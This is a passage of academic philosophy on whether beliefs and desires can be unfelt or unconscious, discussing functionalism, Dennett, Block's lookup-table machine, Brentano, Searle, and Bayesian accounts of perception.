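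Lewis's functionalism is less specific about what is in the head. Lewis proposed collecting commonplaces about mental states, such as that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. A belief is then whatever inner state plays enough of the causal role that these commonplaces describe. It could be an inner sentence in one creature and something different in another. It seems right to allow for this variation. Block imagines that we trade with Martians and enjoy their films, and then discover that their minds work on different principles from ours. It would be chauvinistic to conclude that they had never been intelligent.

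Functionalism also fits Davidson's view that reasons are causes. Gilbert Ryle, who treated mental states as dispositions, thought that a glass's brittleness is just the fact that it breaks easily, not a cause of its breaking. If Nora's desire to escape her guest were a disposition in this sense, it would be hard to say how it caused her to leave when her desire for tea did not. A functionalist can say that both desires are inner states and that only the desire to escape caused her to leave.

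Fodor and Lewis both allow for unfelt beliefs and desires. Some of the commonplaces about desire mention pleasure, but on Lewis's theory a state only has to fit enough of them to count as a desire, and it is vague how many are enough.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that make good sense in light of those states. Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out what she means and what she believes at the same time. He claimed that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about the speaker's beliefs. Davidson could still treat reasons as causes, because he thought every mental event is also a physical event.

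Dennett described the method of interpretation, which he called the "intentional stance", in more detail and contrasted it with two other ways to predict what something will do. We can work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics, or we can assume that it will do what its maker designed it to do. Most people predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its settings, without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery. The intentional stance is useful when both other methods are too difficult.

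To take the intentional stance towards something, we first treat it as a rational agent, then work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purposes. Dennett's working rule is to attribute to it belief in all the truths that its experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. Nora knows where her kettle is, but she probably doesn't know what proportion of her dinner guests wore glasses. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trick of the light or a lie from someone she had reason to trust.

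We next work out what the agent ought to want. We start with basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and the absence of pain, and add desires for whatever the agent believes is the best means to its ends. Finally, we predict that it will do what would further its goals if its beliefs were true. We assume at first that the agent is perfectly rational, and lower our expectations as needed. The method often fails to identify a single action, but it can still rule out most alternatives. A chess player may have dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering.

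Dennett claimed that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way is a believer in the fullest sense. An obvious objection is that a lectern would then be a believer, since we could say that it wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes that it is already there. Dennett replied that this attribution does not help us predict anything new, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and we chose its "beliefs" to fit.

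Dennett allowed that a simple thermostat has something like a belief that the room is too cold. But if we connected the same device to a water tank, its state would be about the water level instead. If we give the thermostat eyes, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel, it becomes much harder to find another setting in which it would work, so its states have much more definite contents. Dennett thought the difference between the thermostat and us was enormous, but only one of degree. Feelings play no part in this account, so the intentional stance allows unfelt beliefs and desires.

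### Whether the patterns are real

If beliefs were just a convenience for observers who can't do the physics, whether someone had any would seem to depend on who was watching. Dennett discussed an example, which he credited to Robert Nozick, of Martians who can predict everything we do by calculating the movements of particles. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, they can predict every movement of his fingers. Dennett argued that the broker could have placed the order with countless other movements and words, with practically the same effect on the market, and that the Martians would miss what these all have in common, which is that each is a way of ordering the shares.

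In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explained what makes such a pattern real. He printed several frames of 900 dots, each made by adding a different amount of random error to five black bars on a white background. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, giving the rule for the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. As the errors multiply, the list grows until this description is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it item by item, whether or not anyone has found that description.

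Talk of beliefs and desires is supposed to compress behaviour in the same way. It leaves out details and allows some errors, but it lets us make good predictions from very little information. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and Fred Dretske objected that they are real. Dennett thought that centres of gravity deserve to count as real because they help us describe real forces. He contrasted them with the centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

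Dennett had not always sounded like a realist. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs and desires don't exist, though we can hardly avoid talking about them. The argument from compression is a good reply to the charge that the patterns exist only in the observer's mind, but it doesn't show what produces them. Dennett agreed, and said that someone can accept the pattern in behaviour while doubting that there is a matching pattern of sentences in the brain. He also accepted that two interpretations of a confused or self-deceived person might fit equally well, and that there would then be no further fact about what the person believed.

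### The table of answers and the Martian puppet

Block imagined a machine that seems to refute any theory on which behaviour is enough. People can type only so many sentences in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. A huge team of programmers records every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random, and types its next line. After the person replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

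The machine always replies sensibly, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He argues that the same method could control a whole robot, because an intelligent creature could have sense organs that register only a finite number of different inputs. Such a robot would act as intelligently as a person in every situation.

Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). In it, a body that looks human has no brain, and its sense organs send radio signals to a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical person would do given any history and any present stimulation, and it sends back signals that move the body's limbs.

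Stalnaker's definitions seem to imply that Block's robot and Peacocke's puppet both have beliefs and desires, since they have all the right dispositions to act. If they feel nothing, Schwitzgebel would count them as borderline believers at best. On Schroeder's theory they want nothing, because looking up an answer doesn't involve learning from rewards.

Fodor and Lewis can deny that either case involves beliefs. Block's machine contains an enormous number of sentences, but none of them produces the range of responses that a belief does. When Nora believes that it is raining, the same state leads her to say so, take an umbrella, and infer that the streets are wet. In the robot, a separate entry in the table produces each of these responses. This explanation doesn't appeal to feeling, and neither does Block's, which blames the extreme simplicity of the machine's processing. We can therefore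 agree that the machine believes nothing and still hold that Nora's belief about the floor is unfelt.

An interpretationist could consistently say that the machine has beliefs, but this is hard to accept once we know how the machine works. Another reply is that the machine's behaviour does differ from ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processing. One obvious difference is that a machine whose table was recorded last year could not discuss this morning's news. Block answers that a castaway may not know the news either, and that this ignorance doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

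Dennett's own reply concerns the size of the table. If there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett told Block that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without the amount of searching growing exponentially with the length of the task. By this definition, the table is not intelligent. The definition also fits his point about thermostats, since anything that could really cope with the world as we do would need a rich internal organisation.

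Block says this reply concedes his main point, because it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. He also asks whether the explosion must never happen or need only come late enough. If it must never happen, people may fail the test too, since our brains may only postpone it. If it need only come late enough, some version of his machine may pass a short test. Block seems right that Dennett can no longer define intelligence by behaviour alone. But the table's size still matters to whether behaviour is good evidence of belief in the actual world, where nothing could store such a table.

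The puppet also raises the question of which thing we are interpreting. An interpretationist can say that the believer, if there is one, is the body together with the computer. The body's behaviour depends on the computer as ours depends on our brains, and the distance between them seems unimportant. If the computer works from a table, the case is the same as Block's robot. If a Martian works out each movement himself, the beliefs and desires are his, and we would predict the body's movements better by treating it as his instrument, for instance when he gets bored. Block makes a related point that sensible answers come out of a two-way radio only because someone at the other end hears the questions.

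William Child, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report, distinguishes "pure" from "supplemented" interpretationism. On the pure view, something has beliefs if we can interpret it as having them, while the supplemented view also requires background conditions to hold. A condition that excluded systems run by stored tables would rule out both Block's robot and Peacocke's puppet. But whether something has beliefs would then depend partly on how it works inside, as functionalists have always held.

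## Must an unfelt belief or desire be able to become conscious?

Nora doesn't feel her belief that the kitchen floor will hold her, but she could call it to mind at any moment. John Searle argued that if she could never become conscious of it, even in principle, it would not be a belief at all. Franz Brentano went further and denied that there are any unconscious mental acts. Other philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are never conscious and that only their effects are.

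### Brentano's case against unconscious mental acts

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano held that every mental act, such as hearing a note, presents some object. He also thought that the person is always aware of the act itself, but he saw no contradiction in the idea of a mental act the person is unaware of. Prata (2023) explains in *Franz Brentano's Rejection of Unconscious Mental Phenomena* that Brentano compared an act of consciousness that nobody is conscious of to an act of seeing that nobody sees. He thought there was no good reason to believe in such unconscious acts, and he tried to show this by answering four kinds of argument for them.

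The most common kind of argument for unconscious mental acts infers one as the cause of something we observe. Suppose a woman recites a poem in a language she has never learned. We might infer that someone recited it at her bedside while she was in a coma, and that she heard it unconsciously. Brentano replied that anyone who argues like this must establish that the event happened, that an unconscious act would explain it, and that no other explanation is nearly as likely. He thought nobody had done all of this. Freud's later argument from slips of the tongue has trouble meeting the last requirement. But these are reasonable requirements for any hypothesis about a hidden cause, and better evidence could meet them. Prata complains that Brentano discussed topics such as clairvoyance and premonitions, which scientists no longer study, and thinks that modern experiments make a much stronger case.

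Other arguments infer an unconscious act from its cause. In Leibniz's argument about the waves, for example, each wave reaches the walker's ear and so supposedly makes her hear something. Brentano replied that we must first rule out that she was aware of hearing the wave and immediately forgot. He added that we must also show that a single wave is the same kind of cause as those that produce conscious hearing, and that whatever kept her from being aware of hearing it didn't also keep her from hearing it. The last point is good, but the appeal to instant forgetting is weaker, because without independent evidence of forgetting, someone could use it to dismiss any unconscious act.

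Brentano also thought that the relation between the strength of a mental act and the strength of our awareness of it supported his own view. When we hear a loud note, he said, our awareness of hearing it is exactly as strong as the hearing. So if an act has any strength, our awareness of it is equally strong, and the act is conscious. This would answer someone who argued that awareness weakens as the act does, so that some acts are too weak for us to be aware of.

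Prata objects that Brentano's evidence comes only from conscious acts. Someone who measures objects in sunshine will find that taller ones cast longer shadows, but it doesn't follow that objects in a dark room cast shadows.

### The regress of awareness

The last argument Brentano considered is that if every mental act were conscious, there would have to be infinitely many of them. Suppose Nora hears the kettle whistle, and a second act makes her aware of hearing it. If the second act must also be conscious, she needs a third to make her aware of the second, and so on. Since nobody has infinitely many mental acts, some must be unconscious.

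Brentano answered that no second act is needed, because Nora's hearing is an awareness of itself as well as of the whistle. According to Textor's *Brentano on Consciousness*, Brentano's main argument was that two acts would present the whistle twice, once in Nora's hearing and again in her awareness of hearing it. But she seems to hear it only once, so there is only one act, which we can describe in two ways. Textor compares the act to a geometrical point, which can be to the left of one point and to the right of another without having any parts.

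The weak step is the claim that a separate awareness of hearing the whistle would present the whistle again. Brentano thought this was evident, but his opponents can reply that the awareness would present only the hearing. Some critics also think the regress returns, because an act that presents itself would have to present itself *as* presenting itself. Textor notes that it is controversial whether Brentano must accept this.

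Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, objected that we are not aware of our hearing as an object. A house appears to us as something we could walk round and see more of, but our own seeing does not appear that way. Antonelli (2021) argues in *Consciousness and Intentionality in Franz Brentano* that reading Brentano as saying a conscious act is aware of itself as an object overlooks what he meant by "object".

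David Rosenthal stops the regress differently. On his theory, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is in it, and that thought is usually unconscious. When Nora consciously hears the whistle, she also has an unconscious thought that she is hearing it. That thought would be conscious only if she had a further thought about it, as she might when carefully examining her own mind.

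Critics ask how an unconscious thought could make anything conscious, since thinking about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious. Rosenthal can reply that a conscious state is just a state that its subject is suitably aware of being in, and a stone is not a state that anyone is in. Another difficulty is that Nora might think she is hearing a whistle when she isn't. Brentano avoids this problem by treating her awareness of hearing as the same act as her hearing, so that she can't have one without the other.

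The regress therefore refutes only the combination of two claims, that every mental act is conscious and that another act always makes it conscious. Brentano rejects the second claim and Rosenthal rejects the first. So the regress doesn't prove that there are unconscious thoughts. Brentano's answer doesn't rule them out either, because even if every *conscious* act is aware of itself, other acts could be unconscious.

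Brentano also distinguished being conscious of an act from noticing it. He could therefore say that the woman who eats while absorbed in her book is conscious of wanting food without noticing that she wants it. This answer is consistent, but it makes his view hard to test, because her failure to report the desire would not count against it.

### Searle's connection principle

Searle accepted that people have unconscious beliefs and desires, but thought these count as mental only because they could become conscious. He called this the "connection principle" and defended it in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992).

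Searle's argument starts from the fact that we always think of a thing in some particular way, or under some "aspect". Water is H₂O, but a child who has never heard of chemistry can want water without wanting it as H₂O. Searle claimed that no facts about neurons or behaviour determine which aspect a desire has. The child's walk to the tap, for example, fits both a desire for water and a desire for H₂O. He also thought that while a desire is unconscious, it consists only of the state of her neurons. It can therefore have an aspect only because those neurons can cause a conscious desire for water. He concluded that a brain state that could not, even in principle, cause a conscious belief or desire is not an unconscious belief or desire.

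Searle included the words "in principle" to allow for obstacles such as repression and brain damage. He used the principle to reject theories on which we speak or see by following unconscious rules we could never bring to mind.

It is hard to deny that human beliefs and desires have aspects, and the belief-desire model depends on them. For example, a thirsty child who believes that a jar contains H₂O, but doesn't know that H₂O is water, won't drink from the jar.

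But this example also suggests that behaviour can reveal the aspect, since a child who wanted H₂O under that description would open the jar. Searle could reply that perhaps the child does want H₂O and has misunderstood the label. We could ask her what the label means, but then we would have to interpret her answer, and so on. At most, this shows that behaviour never *proves* which aspect a desire has. The aspect could still consist in everything the desire does, including how it combines with beliefs in the child's head. On Fodor's view, for instance, a desire for water and a desire for H₂O involve different inner sentences. Searle denied that anything in the brain is a sentence unless someone interprets it as one, so his argument won't persuade anyone who accepts Fodor's view or Lewis's functionalism.

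Searle's argument also requires consciousness to supply the aspect that neurons lack, but he held that conscious states are themselves brain processes. *Intentionality, Qualia, and the Stream of Unconsciousness* (Coleman 2022) raises this point against a related argument of Searle's about unconscious sensory qualities. If some brain processes can have aspects, we need a reason to think that unconscious ones can't. It is also unclear what gives a conscious desire its aspect. Thirst presumably feels much the same to a child and a chemist. The word "water" might run through the child's mind, but something must also give that word its meaning.

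Even if consciousness supplies the aspect, it doesn't follow that a state has that aspect merely because it could cause a conscious state. Coleman says this is like claiming that a bomb with an unlit fuse is, in a sense, exploding now. Searle could instead compare an unconscious desire to a poison, which is poisonous even in its bottle. But a poison in a bottle isn't poisoning anyone, whereas unconscious desires are supposed to be able to affect what we do. Suppose Nora is deep in conversation and reaches for her water rather than her wine without thinking about it. We want to say that she did it because she wanted *water*. If her desire has that aspect only in the sense that she might later have a conscious desire for water, the aspect can't explain why she reached for the water.

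The meaning of "become conscious" is also unclear. Suppose a therapist convinces a man that he believes his brother despises him. The man can now report this belief, but only on the therapist's evidence. *Finkelstein on the difference between conscious and unconscious belief* (2004) discusses D. H. Finkelstein's proposal that a belief is conscious if the person can *express* it simply by saying he has it. The man can't do this, so on this proposal his belief remains unconscious. If learning about a state from evidence were enough to make it conscious, Searle's principle would exclude almost nothing, since we can learn about our blood pressure in the same way.

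There may be other reasons to connect belief with consciousness. A speaker's brain may represent rules of grammar that she can't state, and most philosophers hesitate to say that she believes these rules. One explanation is that she isn't disposed to judge that they are true. Another is that the rules don't combine with her beliefs to produce new ones.

To compare these explanations, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* describes a hypothetical person who is disposed to judge that a certain principle of grammar is true. She also believes that if it is true, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken, but she isn't disposed to infer that he is. She seems irrational, which suggests that she believes the principle. This is a good reason to think that being disposed to make a conscious judgement is enough for belief, but Searle needs the claim that belief requires something of the kind. We would need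 a different case to support that, in which a representation combines freely with someone's beliefs but she could never consciously judge it true.

### Phenomenal intentionality

Searle's claim that consciousness gives a desire its aspect is close to a more general theory called phenomenal intentionality. On this theory, a mental state is fundamentally about something because of what it is like to be in it. Its defenders usually think that there is something it is like to have a thought, such as the thought that it is Tuesday, just as there is something it is like to have a toothache.

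David Pitt holds that the content of a conscious thought consists in a quality of this kind. Nora can tell immediately that she is thinking that the tea has run out and not that it is raining, and Pitt argues that she could do this only if each thought had its own distinctive quality. An opponent can reply that the thought might simply cause her to believe that she is having it, with no distinctive quality to recognise it by.

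If the theory is right, its defenders have to explain what an unfelt belief is about. Some say that it has content in a derivative sense, because it could produce a conscious thought with that content. Others, including Galen Strawson, deny that it has any content. He compares unconscious states to a compact disc, which contains no music but can be used to produce some. Pitt thinks that beliefs are essentially conscious, and Coleman credits him with admitting that if unconscious content is only a disposition, there is really no unconscious content.

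Oddly, this view implies that Nora doesn't strictly believe that there is tea in the kitchen when she is in a dreamless sleep. She only has a disposition to think so. Strawson and Pitt can accept this, since they agree that she will wake up and look for the tea in the usual place.

Beliefs that are active but unconscious are a more serious problem. Suppose it occurs to Nora that it is nearly six, and she starts walking faster because she believes the shop shuts at six, though she doesn't think about the closing time. Her conscious thought and her unconscious belief seem to work together because of what they are about. Coleman argues that this is unintelligible if unconscious states have no genuine content. He also accepts that content depends on mental qualities, so he concludes that active unconscious beliefs have qualities too, but we are not aware of them. He compares these qualities to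 the colours on a reel of film, which are still there when the projector is off.

Many philosophers think an unconscious quality of this kind is impossible. Strawson says it could not exist without consciousness, just as a branch-bending could not exist without a branch. Coleman replies that this assumes such qualities are always modifications of consciousness, which he denies.

Charles Siewert argues from blindsight, a condition in which people with damage to the visual cortex can discriminate things they say they can't see. Yellow and blue look different to most of us, but neither colour looks like anything to someone with blindsight, so her states can't differ in the way our experiences do. Coleman agrees that nothing can look yellow to a person who isn't aware of it. But he thinks that looking yellow involves both a colour quality and an awareness of that quality, and that the quality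 could occur without the awareness.

Coleman seems right that these objections assume what they are supposed to prove, but that shows only that unconscious qualities are possible. He believes in them because he thinks that contents depend on qualities and that some unconscious states have contents. A functionalist can agree that Nora has an active, unconscious belief about when the shop closes, without supposing that the belief has any quality. Coleman also can't rely on Pitt's argument that we need distinctive qualities to know what we are thinking, because a quality that Nora isn't aware of can't help her know anything.

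### Are beliefs and desires ever conscious?

Hume wrote that belief is "something felt by the mind", which distinguishes what we judge to be true from what we merely imagine. He used the word mainly for a conscious episode. *The Limits of the Doxastic* (Crane and Farkas 2022) uses "belief" for a standing state and "judgement" for the episode in which a person consciously accepts that something is true. Unlike a standing belief, a judgement ends when the person's attention moves on.

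Crane and Farkas say that standing states are "primarily or totally unconscious". In earlier work, Crane defended the stronger claim that beliefs are never conscious, arguing that the stream of consciousness consists of events, whereas beliefs are states. But a belief that lasts while we aren't conscious of it may still be conscious at other times. A pain that lasts for an hour also seems to be a state, and it is conscious if anything is.

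Crane and Farkas give a more interesting reason to distinguish beliefs from judgements. They reject a common picture, described by Searle, on which unconscious states are like fish that have the same shape under water as at the surface. In their example, a woman called Sally is certain that dairy cows suffer, can't accept that a cow's life matters as much as a person's, and buys milk for her children. If she asks herself whether buying milk is wrong, she might conclude that it isn't, or she might reflect on the same facts and decide to become a vegan. Crane and Farkas say there may be no fact about whether she has discovered what she believed or made up her mind.

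If Crane and Farkas are right about Sally, Searle's principle has a further problem. Her unconscious state could cause either of two conflicting judgements, so its ability to cause a conscious judgement doesn't give it one definite content. They conclude that a conscious judgement is a simplified model of a messier unconscious state, and they doubt that the unconscious mind divides neatly into beliefs and desires. They still think unconscious states are mental in their own right and represent things, though they do not settle what makes this so. Their view is plausible for complicated moral questions, but less so for Nora's belief that there is tea in the kitchen, which seems as definite before she thinks about it as after.

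Hulse, Read and Schroeder (2004) argue from direction of fit that *desires* are never conscious. Their supporting example, which First Things' *Beliefs & Desires* summarises, is of someone sitting in front of a piece of chocolate and wanting it. They ask which part of her conscious experience is the desire. It isn't the sight of the chocolate. She might say "Get that chocolate!" to herself, but she could also say this while trying to think of an example of an imperative. They think any feelings the desire causes no more make it conscious than a feeling caused by a brick makes the brick conscious.

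This last point is a good warning against confusing a desire with its effects. But the argument from direction of fit relies on the assumption that everything in consciousness has to fit the world, as perceptions do. Someone who thinks she feels drawn to the chocolate will call this feeling a counterexample, because it isn't mistaken if she doesn't have the chocolate. Hulse, Read and Schroeder also cite evidence that desire and conscious thought are centred in different parts of the brain. This is weak support, since a conscious desire could involve both parts.

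Peterson (2017), in *A Puzzle about Desire*, argues that desires have a feeling of their own, which he calls "attraction". He imagines Carson, whose car breaks down in the Nevada desert and who runs out of water on his way to get help. Carson knows that he wants water without watching his own behaviour, and he is about as sure of it as he could be of anything. Peterson argues that if the desire were only a disposition, Carson couldn't know about it so securely and in a way that nobody else could. He would have to know what he would do in various circumstances, and other people can work that out too.

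Hulse, Read and Schroeder could reply that Carson infers his desire from his thirst. Nobody else can feel his thirst, so he would still know about the desire in a way that nobody else could, even though the desire itself was not conscious. This reply fits less dramatic cases, in which we are often unsure what we want. Crane and Farkas describe someone who tries several drinks before finding the one that satisfies her, and suggest that there may be no fact about whether she had wanted that drink all along. But it is odd to say that Carson *infers* that he wants water, so Peterson's explanation seems better in his case.

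If beliefs and desires are never conscious, a state can't be denied the status of a belief or desire because it is unfelt. Some of the remaining disagreement would be verbal, since everyone can agree that a conscious judgement occurs and some unconscious state persists, and still argue about which to call the belief. But Searle could restate his principle to require that a belief be able to cause a conscious *judgement*, and that a desire be able to cause a conscious feeling of attraction. The claim that beliefs and desires are never conscious is compatible with this new principle being true or false, so it leaves open whether something with no conscious life could have beliefs or desires.

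## Does seeing involve judgements we are not aware of making?

Nora looks down at her mug. The rim is round, but she sees it at an angle, so its image in each eye is an ellipse. An oval rim tilted a different way could have produced the same image, and so could a larger mug farther away. In *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, Orlandi repeats a similar example from the vision scientist David Marr. A sudden change in brightness across the image might come from the edge of an object, a shadow, a change of colour or a crack.

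Yet Nora immediately sees one round mug and never considers the alternatives. Since the image alone doesn't determine what is in front of her, many philosophers and psychologists have concluded that she interprets it using something she already knows about mugs, light or space. She isn't aware of interpreting anything, so if interpreting an image means making a judgement, she constantly makes judgements without noticing.

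### Quick judgements and learned signs

In his eleventh-century *Book of Optics*, Ibn al-Haytham held that we sense only light and colour directly, and that we recognise or infer everything else we see, such as size and distance, too quickly and too often to notice. He pointed out that people can reason without knowing it. A child choosing between two apples takes the more beautiful one, and Ibn al-Haytham thought the child must be relying on the premise that the more beautiful thing is better. This example is weak, since the child may just like the look of the apple. He also observed that a practised reader recognises a familiar word at a glance, without going through its letters. This is more persuasive, because the reader once had to work through them.

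René Descartes gave a similar account in his Sixth Replies (1641), where he answered objections to his *Meditations*. When someone sees a stick, light from it causes movements in her eyes and brain, which produce a sensation of colour in her mind. She then judges that there is a stick outside her, and works out its size, shape and distance. Descartes thought we credit this last step to the senses because we have made such judgements since childhood, and make them so fast that we can't tell them apart from sensations. On his account, we could feel these judgements without noticing that we make them.

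George Berkeley rejected this kind of theory in *An Essay Towards a New Theory of Vision* (1709). Writers on optics had said that we judge how far away a thing is from the angle between our two lines of sight. Berkeley replied that nobody is aware of calculating with such angles, and that people who know no geometry judge distances well. He thought that we feel our eyes turn inwards when we look at something close, and that with enough experience this feeling makes us think of nearness, just as a word makes us think of its meaning. He compared this to seeing shame in a man's face. We see only that he has gone red, and this suggests shame to us because we have learned that the two go together.

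Berkeley argued partly from the principle that an idea we don't perceive can't help us perceive anything else. Anyone who believes in unfelt mental states will deny this, but his alternative doesn't depend on the principle. If one thing can come to suggest another through repetition, we don't need to suppose that Nora reasons from one to the other.

The physicist Hermann von Helmholtz introduced the term "unconscious inference" in 1867. He thought that we see whatever would normally cause the stimulation our senses are receiving. If you close an eye and press gently on its outer corner, you see a glow near your nose, because light from that side usually stimulates that part of the retina. The glow remains even though you know there is no light there. Similarly, the sun seems to sink behind a motionless horizon, although we know that the earth is turning.

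Helmholtz admitted that these "inferences" lack the conscious thinking of ordinary ones, but thought their results were equivalent. He also thought they work by association, so he was closer to Berkeley than the word "inference" suggests. Some later psychologists called his view self-contradictory because an inference is conscious by definition, but this is only an objection to the word. In *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, Hatfield raises harder problems for theorists who mean "inference" literally. They have to show that the visual system has the machinery to draw inferences and the concepts to state the premises. They also have to explain how a conclusion could make things *look* a certain way, since concluding that a mug is round doesn't make it look round.

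### Seeing as weighing probabilities

Many vision scientists now express Helmholtz's idea in terms of probability. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, describes theories on which the visual system assigns a credence, or degree of belief from 0 to 1, to each hypothesis about the scene. They use a rule named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

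H is a hypothesis about what is there, and E is the evidence, such as the image in the eye. P(H), the "prior", is how probable the hypothesis is before we consider the evidence. P(E | H), the "likelihood", is how probable this evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. P(H | E), the "posterior", is how probable the hypothesis is after we consider the evidence. P(E) is how probable the evidence is overall, and dividing by it makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

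Orlandi applies Bayes' rule to a picture of discs that are light at the top and dark at the bottom. Most people see bumps lit from above, though dents lit from below would produce the same image. Suppose the prior is 0.9 for bumps and 0.1 for dents, and that either would produce this image with a probability of 0.5. Then the overall probability of the image, P(E), is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, which is 0.5, and the posterior for bumps is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5, or 0.9. The posterior equals the prior because the image is equally likely under both hypotheses.

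Suppose the picture also contains a shadow that is twenty times as probable with light from below as with light from above. The odds go from 9 to 1 in favour of bumps to 20 to 9 in favour of dents, so a viewer who follows the rule should see dents. In fact, other lighting cues easily override the tendency to see light as coming from above.

We can use the same approach when two senses disagree. Suppose Nora is looking at a tea tin and holding it. She estimates its height as 10 cm by sight, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, and 12 cm by touch, with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The standard deviation measures how widely her estimates would scatter if she made many of them. A simple average would give 11 cm, with a standard deviation of about 1.12 cm, so she would do better to use sight alone.

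She can do better still by weighting each estimate by its reliability, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. This is 1 for sight and 0.25 for touch. Dividing each by their total, 1.25, gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 12, or 10.4 cm. Its variance, the square of the standard deviation, is 0.8² × 1² + 0.2² × 2², or 0.8, so its standard deviation is about 0.89 cm. This is lower than the 1 cm for sight alone, even though touch is less reliable than sight. The rule assumes that the errors of the two senses are independent and follow a bell curve, and that every height was equally likely beforehand.

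### An experiment with sight and touch

Ernst and Banks (2002) tested whether people combine sight and touch in this way. Four people judged the height of a simulated horizontal bar, averaging 55 mm. They saw a three-dimensional image of the bar in a mirror and felt it between finger and thumb, with their hand hidden beneath the mirror. Devices pushed back against the finger and thumb as a solid bar would. Because the bar was simulated, the experimenters could make its visible height differ from its felt height by up to 6 mm. They could also make sight less reliable by scattering the dots that made up the image to random depths.

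They first tested each sense alone. Using touch, people could pick the taller of two bars 84% of the time when the heights differed by about 8.5%. To do as well by sight, they needed a difference of only 4% when the image was clear, but 20% when it was noisiest. If people follow the rule, these figures imply that sight should have a weight of roughly 0.82 with the clear image and 0.15 with the noisiest one.

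When people used both senses, the weight they gave to sight fell as the noise increased, much as the rule predicted. Their precision also closely matched the prediction that two senses together would be more precise than either alone. The noise varied at random from trial to trial and each bar was present for only one second, so people must have adjusted the weights within that second. They received no feedback. None of them noticed that the visible and felt heights ever differed, so they can't have been deliberately choosing a height between the two.

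This is impressive for such a simple rule, though only four people were tested. The heights they saw and felt also differed by only 11% at most, and Ernst and Banks thought that with larger differences people might disregard one of the senses. According to Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005), the studies that found nearly optimal combination used visible and felt objects in the same place. That makes sense, since there is little reason to combine the height of a bar you see with the height of a different one you feel.

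The experiment doesn't test whether people use priors, because the rule treated every height as equally probable beforehand. It also doesn't show that anything in the brain calculates weights. Ernst and Banks describe a simpler possibility, in which each of many neurons responds most strongly to a particular height. A clear image produces a sharp peak of activity around one height, while touch produces a broader peak around another. Multiplying the two patterns gives a new peak closer to the sharp one, just as if something had calculated how reliable each sense was.

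### Are these states beliefs?

Stephen Stich argued in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978) that states like these are not beliefs but "subdoxastic" states, which help to cause beliefs. (The example above of a person who accepts a principle of grammar but won't infer that Chomsky is mistaken comes from a later discussion with the same title.)

One of his examples comes from experiments by Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of dots, one to each eye. The pattern looked flat when the copies were identical, but when Julesz shifted a patch of dots slightly sideways in one copy, the patch seemed to float in front of the rest or behind it. The viewers could report the depth but couldn't say what made them see it. Something in their visual systems must have registered the shift.

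Stich gives two reasons to deny that the viewers believed the dots had shifted. First, they couldn't report this or become conscious of it, whereas people can normally report what they believe. He makes an exception for beliefs that something such as repression is blocking, but not for states that are by nature closed to consciousness, which Searle's principle would also exclude.

His other reason is that beliefs combine freely with one another. If the experimenter told Nora that he had shifted the dots, she could infer that he had altered the pattern, or that she had lost a bet with a friend. The state in her visual system leads to little besides beliefs about how deep the patch looks. The experimenter could easily give her the belief by telling her about the dots, but he could not put her visual system into that state by doing so.

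The second reason is more useful for deciding whether beliefs can be unfelt. Defining beliefs as states people can report rules out unreportable beliefs without teaching us anything about the mind. But we can test how freely a state combines with others without referring to consciousness. Nora's belief that the kitchen floor will hold her passes this test even while she feels nothing about the floor, but her visual system's response to the dots fails it.

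Stich's hardest case is an experiment in which E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one of which he had retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in that one but generally couldn't say what was different. Some might have noticed the pupils if he had asked about them, so perhaps they believed all along that the pupils were larger. Stich thinks the question would have given them a new belief. If one of the men had noticed that her earlobes were larger in that photograph, he wouldn't have inferred that several of her features were larger. He probably would have inferred this if he had already believed that her pupils were larger.

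Gilbert Harman drew the opposite conclusion. He held that seeing involves inference all the way back to the stimulation of the retina, and that inference uses beliefs, so even this stimulation is something the perceiver believes. Stich was willing to accept that inference goes that far back, but concluded that some inferences start from states that are not beliefs, which seems right. *Literal Perceptual Inference* builds on Harman's account to argue that perception involves inference in the full sense of the word. Even if it does, whether the premises are beliefs is a separate question.

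### What the Müller-Lyer illusion shows

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length. One has fins that point inwards at its ends, like an arrow with two heads, and the other has fins that point outwards. The line with outward fins looks longer, even after Nora measures both and learns that they are equal.

If seeing the lines as unequal were the same as believing they are unequal, she would now have contradictory beliefs. But she doesn't seem confused. She will bet that the lines are equal, and if she needs a strip of paper as long as one of them, she will measure the other. So how the lines look to her is not a belief about their lengths.

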